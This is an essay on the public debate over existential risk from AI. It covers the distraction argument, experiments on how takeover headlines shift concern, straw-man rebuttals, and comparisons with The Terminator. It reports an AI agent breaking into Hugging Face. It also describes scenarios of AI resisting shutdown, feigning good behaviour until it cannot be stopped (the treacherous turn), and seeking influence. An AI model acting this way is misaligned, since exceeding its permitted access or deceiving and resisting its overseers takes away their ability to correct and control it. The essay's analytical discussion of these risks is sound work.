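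Despite the headline, Ball also disputes the evidence. He says that Hubinger's 10 percent seems "plucked out of thin air". He also complains that when CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the July incident in which OpenAI's AI broke into Hugging Face. These are fair criticisms of Hubinger and Coxon, since a number without reasoning deserves little weight and one break-in is a long way from extinction. But the core risk claim contains no number, and showing that an estimate has no basis doesn't show that the true figure is low.

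Ball's account of the break-in relies on Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who called the takeover claim speculative (not the Margaret Mitchell of the 2023 statement). She points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and that its engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. Ball concludes that the AI was not out of control, because its operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention". With that condition, Ball concedes a good deal to advocates, who worry about systems that people could stop in principle but fail to stop in time, including through inattention.

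His argument about blame is stronger. Many reports said the model had "gone rogue", which made it sound like a criminal and drew attention away from the company whose carelessness had allowed the incident. People could object to that description whether they expect AI to end civilisation or find the idea ridiculous.

A second article by Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, moves further from the evidence. He writes that the real counter-argument is about framing, not numbers or probabilities. In his account, the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long history of stories about intelligent machines, and journalists assume that whoever builds a technology must understand its dangers best. This may well explain why the public took Coxon so seriously, but it doesn't show whether he was wrong.

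### The argument premise by premise

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues used that editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and remarks by Gebru, among others, to reconstruct the distraction argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
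   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from addressing those harms.

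The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. For each claimed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. The paper finds no evidence that warnings caused the rise. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and rapid development then made more people worry. The same reply applies to Marcus's claim about venture capitalists.

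Technology executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and members of civil society also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The paper also argues that tobacco and energy executives once dominated policy discussions while playing down risks, so the influence of AI executives probably comes from their wealth and position. This reply is weaker, because Gebru's argument requires only that the warnings help executives use their influence, not that the warnings gave it to them.

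Some evidence counts against the claim that AI companies emphasize future dangers to distract the public from present harms. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that companies do respond to present harms that embarrass them. The same year, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted the public to dwell on future dangers would have little reason to do that. The strategy could also backfire, because frightened voters may demand more regulation now.

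**Legislation.** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. But these examples date from 2023 and 2024, and the reaction to Coxon has since given this part of the first premise more support. It is still unclear whether the new proposals delayed any work on fraud or deepfakes.

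The authors dispute the second premise, arguing that more concern about one risk need not mean less about another. They cite steady or growing search interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. But they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, removing bias and toxic material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless against extinction, in which case the two aims would compete for the same money.

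They conclude that the evidence mostly fails to support the distraction argument. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, has an interest in the outcome because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru attacked. The other six list only academic institutions. Most of the evidence they cite is public, and its gaps are easy to see.

### What happened when people read the warnings

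Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

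Participants in the three main treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

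The table shows how the existential-risk headlines affected these ratings. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses in the study, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
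| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven effects on those ratings were positive, though most were too small to distinguish from chance. The exception, a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third study. The third study's participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

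Some readers thought this settled the question. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reported that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. That wording fits the mixed results better than her paper's title does.

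### What the experiments leave untested

The critics are mainly worried about limited time and money, and the public's ratings are only indirect evidence about how these are divided. A participant can raise every rating at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on deepfakes, and a foundation can't give the same money to both causes. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, whereas Coxon's warning dominated the news for days.

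Editors face a similar limit on space. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* observed that takeover scenarios are easy to talk about because they are so vivid, which doesn't mean they pose the greatest risk. If journalists choose stories for their vividness, the public could hear less about biased algorithms but still report as much concern about them when researchers ask.

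At least some legislators are aware of the danger of distraction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of the British House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The same committee said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. A better test of whether takeover warnings distract from present harms would compare bills, hearings and grants on those harms before and after a prominent warning, and September 2026 is an obvious starting date.

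### Priorities and truth

Suppose such a study found that Coxon's post had pushed fraud and deepfakes off the agenda in Washington and London. Legislators would have a reason to divide their time differently, but the finding wouldn't change how likely the core risk claim is to be true.

Calling a warning a distraction, like calling a fear exaggerated, also assumes some estimate of the danger. Hubinger, whose estimate is above 10 percent, could say that copyright disputes distract from extinction. So if Ball wants to persuade legislators that they have their priorities wrong, he can't set probabilities aside in favour of framing. Both he and the legislators need at least a rough estimate of the danger.

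Reducing present harms and reducing the risk of losing control of AI often would not compete. If the law had made AI companies pay for the damage they cause, OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to secure its tests, whether one regards the break-in at Hugging Face as ordinary negligence or as an early sign of lost control. Where the two aims do compete, as they might over cleaning training data, the choice depends on how serious the risk of losing control is, and the distraction argument does not settle that.

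## The case that the rebuttal is a straw man

When critics bring up *The Terminator*, people who defend the core risk claim usually reply that they never predicted anything like it and that the critic is attacking a straw man. Philosophers who study argument have described several kinds of straw man, along with cases where using one isn't a mistake. By these philosophers' standards, the accusation is fair to only some critics of AI warnings.

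### Distorting, selecting and inventing

Textbooks describe the straw man as a distortion. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey illustrate it with a quarrel about academic hiring. One philosopher reports that many people want the American Philosophical Association to amend the costly and stressful job interviews at its Eastern meeting. Another replies that abandoning the system completely would be undesirable. Nobody had proposed that, so the reply doesn't address the real proposal.

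Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made a similar switch in *When It Comes To AI, Think Protopia, Not Utopia Or Dystopia* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge. He described pessimists as people who foresee "malevolent computers and robots" enslaving humanity or driving it to extinction. He answered that computers will not turn evil, because jealousy and the desire for revenge came to us through evolution, and nobody has designed such emotions into machines. But the machines in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) destroy people without any ill will.

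Shermer had some opportunity to learn of this version. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both contributed to the discussion of Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*, which Edge published in 2014 and framed partly as a response to Bostrom. Shermer may still not have read Bostrom's book. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supposed in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some contributors had not had time to. Shermer's 2015 essay names no pessimists, so he could also have had films and newspapers in mind, but he applied his objection to "most such prophecies", which include Bostrom's.

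A critic can also mislead without distorting the other side's arguments. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) identified a form of the fallacy that philosophers now call the weak man. The critic refutes the worst argument the other side makes and writes as if that refuted the rest. In one of Aikin and Casey's examples, a supporter of local food says that it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, travels less far and sustains local farming. The opponent shows that the shorter journeys save hardly any fuel and calls the whole movement "loco". The opponent may be right about the fuel, but has not answered the other two reasons.

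Don Howard's *Apocalyptomania* begins with something close to a weak man. Howard set out to refute a 2017 speech in which Elon Musk told American state governors that AI was an existential risk. Howard remarked that the argument is "rarely spelled out in detail" and took its basic idea to be that once AI outstrips human intelligence, it will decide to keep people as pets, treat them as expendable or exterminate them as a threat. Musk is a very prominent advocate, so Howard was not inventing an opponent. But a speech to governors is unlikely to contain the best version of an argument that Bostrom had set out at book length three years earlier.

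Aikin and Casey added the hollow man in 2011, in which the critic makes up a position and attributes it to a group too vaguely defined for anyone to object, often with "some say". Their example is a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* column in which Peggy Noonan wrote an outrageous speech for "some left-wing men". On AI, the media scholar W. Russell Neuman comes close to this in remarks published by Shah on the website Thought Economics. Neuman complains that "Doomers" attribute human traits to computers, such as the idea that a computer "wants to eat your lunch", but he doesn't name a doomer who thinks so. The case is borderline because the phrase is only a figure of speech for rivalry and some people surely do talk about AI that way.

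When a debate has more than two sides, a critic can also attribute one opponent's real view to another. Lewiński (2013), in *Polylogical fallacies*, calls this a collateral straw man. He illustrates it with an imagined exchange between candidates in Egypt's 2012 presidential election. A supporter of the old regime accuses a secular progressive of wanting the Islamic order that the Muslim Brotherhood's candidate had called for.

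Shermer does much the same in *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* (Skeptic, 2024). He quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth will die, adds that Yudkowsky "is not the only AI Dystopian", and lists people who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. One signatory, Gary Marcus, wants AI regulated but dismisses predictions of extinction. The letter asked for six months' delay and warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, so signing it is poor evidence that someone shares Yudkowsky's view.

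### What readers take a rebuttal to mean

A weak man can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because people in ordinary conversation assume that a speaker has chosen what is most relevant. A critic who answers one argument and then stops therefore implies that it is the other side's best. Zador and LeCun's article, which omits instrumental goals, could easily leave that impression.

A straw man rarely fools the person whose view it misrepresents. Bostrom knows what he wrote, but a magazine reader may not, and Bostrom isn't there to object. For this reason, Aikin and Casey give the audience a large role in *Straw Man Arguments*, and psychologists have run experiments on how far straw men persuade audiences. In *Straw man* (2017), Aikin and Casey add that people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know what an accurate representation would be. This puts newcomers to a subject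 at a disadvantage, and most people who read about AI risk in a newspaper are newcomers.

The same chapter warns of lasting effects on communities that accept such arguments. For AI, one such effect could be that people who have learned to equate the danger with malice fail to recognize warning signs in a system that does damage without malice.

### When a weak version is a fair target

Aikin and Casey do not think that every distorted, selected or invented argument is a fallacy. A music teacher who tells a pupil that her playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to draw her attention to her intonation. Logic textbooks include many arguments that few sensible people would make, because students can practise on them without attacking anyone. Aikin and Casey think these devices become fallacious when a speaker uses them to close a discussion too early and to make the opponent look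 incompetent.

By that standard, a critic may fairly refute a poor argument for AI risk if real people hold it, and clearing away a popular mistake can improve the discussion that follows. A public opinion researcher writing at Econlib argues that anyone who alleges a straw man should check surveys to see whether the view is as common as the critic says, because a foolish view can still be extremely common. Before studying economics at 17, the researcher had never heard that a minimum wage might have any drawback, so the simple view was the only one around for a critic to rebut.

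MIRI conceded in 2014 that some contributors to the Edge discussion might be answering arguments that they had heard from others and that MIRI's own researchers did not make. If so, those contributors had not invented an opponent, but rebutting those arguments still would not justify concluding that MIRI was wrong.

A critic can prevent that confusion by saying which version is the target. In Aikin and Casey's example, two people are discussing arguments against gay marriage, and one of them brings up "one particularly bad one", a blogger's claim that if gay marriage were allowed, nothing would stop him from marrying his box turtle. Both know that other arguments exist, and neither pretends that refuting this one settles the matter. Shermer makes a similar distinction in his 2024 article, writing "Forget the Hollywood version" before describing an AI that destroys people inadvertently because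 nobody can stop it.

Starting with a film is also fair if the objection works just as well against the serious claim. Another contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the collection in which Shermer's essay appeared, addressed the worry that a system told to secure energy might do so at the expense of human safety. The contributor replied that this assumes AI will arrive "faster than we can design fail-safe precautions", whereas engineers have always built safeguards into table saws and cars as they went along. Advocates may think this reply complacent, but they can't call it a straw man, because the machine in the example has no malice or emotions.

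Lewiński has argued for an even more lenient, "critique-friendly" standard. It depends on how precise the local rules for interpreting people are, and on whether the participants expect cooperation or combat. Courts have fairly precise rules, while online political arguments have loose ones and everyone in them expects a fight. Lewiński thinks that a hostile paraphrase in such an argument may be harsh but reasonable criticism, even if textbooks would call it a straw man. Lowry's joke about a Chinese Skynet would probably count as reasonable criticism by this standard.

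This advice is sensible for judging arguments on social media, and it protects critics from opponents who call every unflattering summary unfair. It is less suited to newspaper columns. Lewiński drew his examples from online discussions, where the target can reply at once and onlookers can compare the criticism with the reply. For a column's readers, who include some legislators, the column may be the only thing they see on the subject that week.

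### Improving an argument too much

Advocates are prone to the opposite error of replacing a poor argument with a better one that its holder never made, which Aikin and Casey call the iron man. Their main example comes from a 2012 television interview in which the Republican politician Eric Cantor said he did not accept that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, although Reagan had. A blogger defended Cantor by pointing out that tax rates were much lower overall by 1986, and called the interviewer dishonest. The blogger's claim about tax rates was easier to defend than Cantor's, but the interviewer had been asking about something else. By improving Cantor's argument, the blogger made an accurate question look like an attack on a straw man.

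Suppose a senator says that robots will soon wake up and turn on us, and a scientist answers that software doesn't wake up. An advocate might then say that the senator really meant instrumental goals, and accuse the scientist of attacking a caricature. But the scientist answered what the senator said. If the advocate has a better argument, the honest course is to agree with the scientist about the robots and then present that argument as a new one.

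Shermer's 2024 article summarises *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book by the documentary film-maker James Barrat, who holds that a superintelligence "won't have to hate us to destroy us". In Shermer's summary, Barrat's machine is also presumably self-aware and for that reason "wants" energy and resources. If the summary is right, a critic who attacks the claim of self-awareness is attacking something an advocate wrote, and other advocates can't dismiss the objection just because their own arguments don't assume self-awareness.

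There are good reasons for improving an opponent's case, as Aikin and Casey acknowledge. People are more likely to reach the truth by testing the best arguments, and inarticulate speakers may have a point. They think it goes wrong in four circumstances:

- The improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed.
- It would take more time than people have, when more important matters are waiting.
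- Responding would encourage the speaker to produce more bad arguments.
- The improvement makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

*Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016) treats the line between properly and improperly improving an argument as a limit on the virtue of open-mindedness. The last circumstance on the list matters most for AI, because "that's a straw man" is such a common reply. Before giving that reply, advocates should check whether someone on their own side made the claim being rebutted.

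### Shermer and Torres in 2017

A 2017 exchange shows how difficult it can be to apply these distinctions to a whole article. *Skeptic* ran a special section on the dangers of AI, which included Shermer's *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*. Émile Torres, who had previously written for the Future of Life Institute, replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 24 October. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) called Shermer's argument "a jumble of misconstrued ideas".

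Shermer starts well by writing that the fears go beyond Frankenstein's monster and "Hollywood's Skynet", though he considers them permutations of the same old myth about people playing God. He then separates two outcomes that pessimists expect. Either amoral AI becomes so intelligent that people cannot stop it from inadvertently destroying them, or malevolent machines enslave or exterminate them. He cites Yudkowsky and Bostrom for the amoral version, in which an imaginary paperclip maximiser runs out of metal and starts using any atoms within reach, including those in human bodies. Shermer explains that "it is not that AI is evil so much as it is amoral".

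Torres agrees that the first half of the article identifies some of the experts' worries correctly, but faults the objections that follow. The table compares the views Shermer attacked with what the researchers he cited believed.

| View that Shermer attributed to pessimists | Did the researchers he cited hold it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial minds would resemble human ones | No. They stressed how different such minds could be | Straw man |
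| A superintelligence would be evil, vengeful or eager to dominate | No. They expected harm from indifference | Straw man, but a fair reply to the films |
| An AI could want something | Yes, in the sense of pursuing a goal, which they thought possible without feelings | Meets the substance, but fails |
| AI could become dangerous too fast for people to react | Yes, Yudkowsky and Bostrom did | Meets the substance |
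| The future with superintelligence is bleak | Only if its goals are wrong. They also thought it could be wonderful | Misdescribes the people, but has little bearing on the risk |

The objection to evil machines is the clearest straw man in the article. Shermer argues that nobody would program vengeance or aggression into a computer, and quotes Pinker's remark about alpha-male psychology in support. This is strange, because Shermer had already explained why the objection doesn't address the concern. Torres answers that people who build a suburb destroy ant colonies without hating ants, because they are more powerful and want the land for something else. A superintelligence could treat people the same way, and it wouldn't need a body like the Terminator's if it could reach laboratory equipment, satellites or the economy through a network.

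Torres is even harsher about Shermer's argument from feelings. Shermer quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who holds that an AI without feelings will be "unable to want to do anything at all". Torres calls this "perhaps the most egregious error in the article" and "a complete red herring". The argument is poor, since a heat-seeking missile has no emotions and still strikes its target, as the researcher Olle Häggström has pointed out. But here Shermer is addressing the core risk claim, so the argument is not a straw man or a red herring. If Chorost were right that pursuing a goal requires feelings, a machine without them could not pursue goals that conflict with ours, and the risk claim would fail for every such machine.

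Shermer's strongest argument is that most technologies improve in small steps, "including and especially AI", so there would be time to see a superintelligence coming. This contradicts a view Yudkowsky did hold. Yudkowsky had calculated that a brain running a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and warned that by the time people decided to act they would already have lost.

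Torres replies that AI differs from other technologies, such as cars, because it could build better versions of itself. Each improvement might then speed up the next. Asked how probable this is, Torres admits that "no one really knows". Torres is less careful in the same passage of the debate, calculating that a simulated brain could earn a doctorate in under five minutes, when the average is more than eight years. The arithmetic is right at Yudkowsky's speed, but it covers only thinking, and many doctoral students spend much of their time waiting for experiments that a faster brain would not speed up.

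So the two really did disagree about speed, and Shermer's position does not depend on any film. His March 2017 column, *Apocalypse A.I.*, called the development of AI slow. Few people would say that now, though development could still be gradual enough to allow corrections. Even gradual development would not refute the core risk claim, since people might see a problem coming and still fail to deal with it.

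The column contains two other objections to the serious claim. One comes from the engineer Alan Winfield, who lists the steps that must happen before disaster: people build AI equal to humans, it comes to understand how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts consuming resources "accidentally or maliciously", and people fail to pull the plug. Winfield concludes that the risk is "improbable" though "not impossible". By including accidents, he covers a case that the talk of evil computers leaves out. The core risk claim doesn't depend on every step, since a system could become dangerous without improving itself, but it does depend on some of them, including the failure to switch the system off. Torres's reply does not discuss these steps.

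The other objection, that predictions of apocalypse have a "zero percent historical success rate", also applies to any version of the claim. It is weaker than it sounds, because if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. The record is more informative about catastrophes that leave survivors, though it is little evidence about a technology that didn't exist when the earlier predictions were made.

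### Where Torres overreaches

Torres also complains that Shermer sorts people into utopians and dystopians. The complaint is half right. Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky think a well-designed superintelligence could make life far better, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Shermer's example of a utopian, has expressed serious concern about the risk. But Shermer also wrote that most AI scientists belong to neither camp and spend their time making machines a little smarter.

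A similar problem affects Torres's claim that "no serious AI expert" fears an evil superintelligence. It may have been true, but the word "serious" makes it hard to test, because Torres could exclude anyone who did fear one. Torres also repeats a researcher's plea for someone to make Pinker read "anything on the issue that isn’t a news story", and suspects that Shermer has not seriously engaged with the literature. Aikin and Casey hold that a straw man is fallacious partly because it makes an opponent look unworthy of a hearing, and doing the same in reply to a straw man doesn't help. Shermer had quoted Yudkowsky and Bostrom at some length, but half of his objections were to something other than their arguments.

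The same issue of *Skeptic* also included *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* (Graves, 2017), which argued that future systems might not share our goals and that we should be "very careful about anthropomorphizing AI". Anyone who read the whole issue would have found the argument that Shermer's objections missed. People online often read a single article, so they are much less likely to see it.

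In a 2024 article, Shermer dismisses the Hollywood version of AI risk by name, but the first two of his seven objections still address it. They are that AI has no need of human emotions such as anger and that it will lack our drive to dominate. He also writes that Bostrom's "treacherous turn" will come with road signs warning of a sharp bend. But Bostrom coined the phrase for a system that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people only once they can no longer stop it. If Bostrom is right, there may be no signs, so Shermer needs to show that such a deception would fail.

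One of the newer objections does engage with the serious claim. Shermer borrows the philosopher Peter Singer's image of an "escalator of reason" to suggest that a mind able to reason might become genuinely moral. Chorost adds that an AI capable of covering the Earth with solar panels would know that doing so was wrong. But knowing what people consider wrong is different from caring about it. The objection also fits badly with the passage from Pinker that Shermer quoted in 2017, in which Pinker calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself". If intelligence doesn't make an AI want to dominate, Shermer needs some further reason to think it would make an AI want to be good.

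### A test for any such rebuttal

The logician Walton saw that the hard part of proving a straw man is establishing what the other person's position really was. A reader can get most of the way by asking these questions:

1. Whose claim is the critic rebutting? Look for a name and a quotation, and if possible read the original.
2. Did that person say it? If not, do surveys or published statements show that other people believe it?
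3. Does the critic acknowledge that there are other versions?
4. Remove the hatred, the robots and the sudden awakening. Does the objection still work?
5. Does the conclusion go further than the version the critic refuted?

The fourth question is usually the most useful, and it is best to ask it of each objection separately. Lowry's remark about nuclear weapons fails it, but his remark about unplugging the machine passes, so an advocate who calls the second remark a straw man has not answered it.

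## The case that the films are right in outline

Some people who worry about AI reject the straw-man reply altogether. They think that *The Terminator* gets the danger broadly right and that advocates should stop saying otherwise.

This view was appealing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, reported that 22 July had been nicknamed "Skynet Day" and wrote that Skynet now "looks more like a forecast". Two months later, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, described films about killer AI as feeling "more real than ever". The break-in resembled the Terminator films in one way, since a system did something its makers had not foreseen. But the agents were not fighting off an attempt to shut them down, and nobody died. A pseudonymous blogger had made the better argument for the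 likeness four years earlier, based on the films' plots.

### What Skynet wants

The blogger skluug posted *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not* on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2022. The post reduces the case for concern to two statements: people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and this AI may not share their goals. These two statements are very close to the core claim about AI risk. In skluug's view, they also explain why films about rogue AI are plausible enough to be popular.

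Skynet shows no hatred of humanity in the first two *Terminator* films, according to skluug, who rewatched them. Advocates often cite such hatred as the difference between the film and their own concern. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that a network of defence computers "got smart" and "saw all people as a threat". In *Terminator 2* (1991), a reprogrammed Terminator explains that Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, takes over strategic defence and becomes self-aware 25 days later. Its operators panic and try to pull the plug, so Skynet launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will eliminate its enemies in America. skluug suggests that people who remember a hateful machine may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an AI character calls humanity a plague.

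So skluug is right about the hatred. skluug also claims that Skynet's survival is an instrumental goal, but the dialogue doesn't quite establish that. Skynet would need some further goal that being switched off would prevent it from achieving, and neither speech states one, so people who share skluug's view have had to supply it. According to The Next Web (2019), Skynet's makers programmed it to safeguard the world, and others suppose it had orders to eliminate threats. Those are reasonable guesses about a defence computer, but a viewer could also conclude that Skynet simply wants to live. HAL is a better example of survival as an instrumental goal, because it thinks being shut down would endanger the ship's mission.

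In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun described HAL's attack as "an act of self-preservation", and they didn't accuse the films of showing hateful machines. Their point about survival instincts is a good answer to stories about a computer that simply wants to live, but not to HAL's story, which makes their article a weaker rebuttal of the films.

### Why advocates disown the films

In March 2021, Matthew Yglesias, the host of the policy podcast *The Weeds*, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger was real. Piper answered that AI risk didn't look much like the film, and that "crazy sci-fi" had damaged work on the subject. She said that if people imagined robots that came to loathe humanity and shot everyone, they would naturally find the idea ridiculous.

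In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a conversation published by MIRI, the podcaster Sam Harris called the film scenario of machines spontaneously becoming malicious a "cartoon fear" and a straw man, because nobody in the debate expected it. He allowed that some path might lead to armies of hostile robots. Yudkowsky added that people on all sides were tired of journalists who illustrated every article with a picture of the Terminator. He said nobody sensible thought that computer chips would break the laws of physics and acquire a wish to be nasty.

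Piper and Harris were both wrong about the film if they meant that Skynet acts from hatred. Harris may still have been right about his critics, because some of them were rebutting the idea of a malicious machine. Shermer, for example, had argued at length that nobody would program vengeance into a computer.

One of Yudkowsky's own examples in the same conversation sounds rather like *Terminator 2*. He imagines asking an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. The task would require new biotechnology but no moral judgement. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable system would find it convenient to build other superintelligences, fortify the strawberries and, as in the film, prevent anyone from switching it off.

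Yudkowsky has a better reason for distancing himself from Hollywood films, which is that their plots depend on someone being stupid. He thinks the first general AI will come from a research laboratory whose staff know better than to tell it to make paperclips or end all war. He expects them to fail anyway because it is technically hard to give a system a particular goal and make it keep that goal. He also worries that a careless version might be ready two years before a safe one. A viewer who blames Skynet on reckless generals could wrongly conclude, in his view, that sensible people would be safe.

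In the forum post, skluug suspects a simpler motive. People find *The Terminator* silly, and advocates say that AI risk is nothing like it because they don't want to seem silly too. This would be harmless if they were rejecting only the one-liners and the time travel, but skluug thinks they also reject the part about a rogue AI, which they do believe. The post calls that "fundamentally dishonest", though it blames motivated reasoning rather than deliberate deceit. It also predicts that the denial will backfire, because listeners who are told that the danger is not like *The Terminator*, and then hear about an AI that might exterminate humanity, will wonder whether they have misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something.

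The charge of dishonesty is too broad. Piper said that AI risk didn't look "much like" the film, which is defensible for anyone who pictures a man with a shotgun. Saying that the two have nothing in common would be misleading.

### Christiano's scenarios and the Vox article

Dylan Matthews's Vox article *AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier* shows how a writer can go wrong by stressing the difference between the films and the real risk. It drew on *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

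Christiano began by rejecting the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He thought two other outcomes were more likely. In the first, which he called "going out with a whimper", AI becomes very good at pursuing whatever people can measure. A police force that uses it to reduce reported crime might suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. Something similar happens in business and politics, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society, perhaps without ever agreeing that anything has gone wrong.

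In the second outcome, which Christiano called "going out with a bang", developers keep the systems that perform well in training, but a system that seeks influence for itself also has a reason to perform well, because doing so gets it more influence. Such systems look harmless and make themselves useful while people can still correct them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster leaves people too weak to recover from a widespread failure of automation, and the systems stop cooperating.

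Matthews took "influence" in the second scenario to mean persuasion. In his version, society breaks down and people are left taking advice from machines that are good at getting their way. The researcher Carl Shulman complained in a comment that readers would think the scenarios contained no robot armies, when conflict with humanity could well involve them.

Christiano agreed, replying as paulfchristiano that he had meant every kind of influence, with control of the military as a central example, and that the second scenario "really is more like Terminator". He wasn't sure whether Matthews had misread the scenario and so contrasted it with the film, or had chosen the contrast first and let it shape his description. skluug points out that the article also got the film wrong by saying that people built Skynet to slaughter people. Someone who appears to be Matthews admitted under the forum post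 that he hadn't seen *The Terminator* in a while.

Christiano did not want to emphasise robot armies. He expected people to lose control before machines could defeat a united humanity, because "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". A reader who pictured the war might conclude that unity was the solution, when it would only buy time. He also thought someone with common sense would disbelieve "robots kill everyone" and ask how things had got so far out of hand beforehand. Shulman replied that machines end up controlling the means of force either way, and that saying so helps people understand the result.

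Both points are fair, and they suggest that the film is least useful on prevention. It shows an outcome that Christiano thinks is possible, but very little of the period when people could have stopped it. Christiano also wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, which is a more optimistic view than that of *The Terminator*.

### Yglesias on the arms race

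Yglesias had not been satisfied with Piper's answer, and a month after the forum post he took up the post's argument in *The case for Terminator analogies* (Slow Boring, 2022). He suspects that most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger in a leather jacket, and so think anyone who mentions the film in connection with AI is an idiot. He thinks the relevant event is the nuclear war, which happens almost entirely offscreen.

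Yglesias thinks the *Terminator* series is especially good on why people would build a machine like Skynet. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor, the mother of the future resistance leader, tries to prevent Skynet by destroying the research behind it. In the third film, it turns out that she only delayed it. Yglesias finds that realistic because the American armed forces would restart the research for fear of falling behind Russia and China. For the same reason, he argues, an American ban on AI research would only pass the lead to China. He concludes that somebody has to solve the technical problem of building a safe superintelligence.

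Yglesias's conclusion goes further than his argument, because he rules out sabotage and a ban by one country but doesn't discuss an agreement that several countries could monitor. He is more persuasive about the rivalry itself, which helps answer Lowry's claim that nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI nuclear weapons. In *Terminator 2*, Congress funds Skynet after its maker's computers have flown uncrewed stealth bombers with a perfect record. That is a believable reason to trust a machine, even if few governments would hand over all of their strategic defence within a month. Kellman and Bahr report that the US Defense Department is rapidly expanding its use of AI, although that is a long way from letting AI decide whether to launch missiles.

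### What skluug conceded

The forum post drew much criticism, and its author, skluug, accepted some of it. The post had used "AI risk" to mean existential risk from misalignment, but other AI risks, such as a biased hiring program, are nothing like Skynet. After hearing from someone who had surveyed researchers, skluug withdrew the claim that Yudkowsky and Christiano fairly represent the whole field. Skluug also agreed that the passage on dishonesty was "a little too idealistic", because the right answer depends on who is asking and how much time there is to explain.

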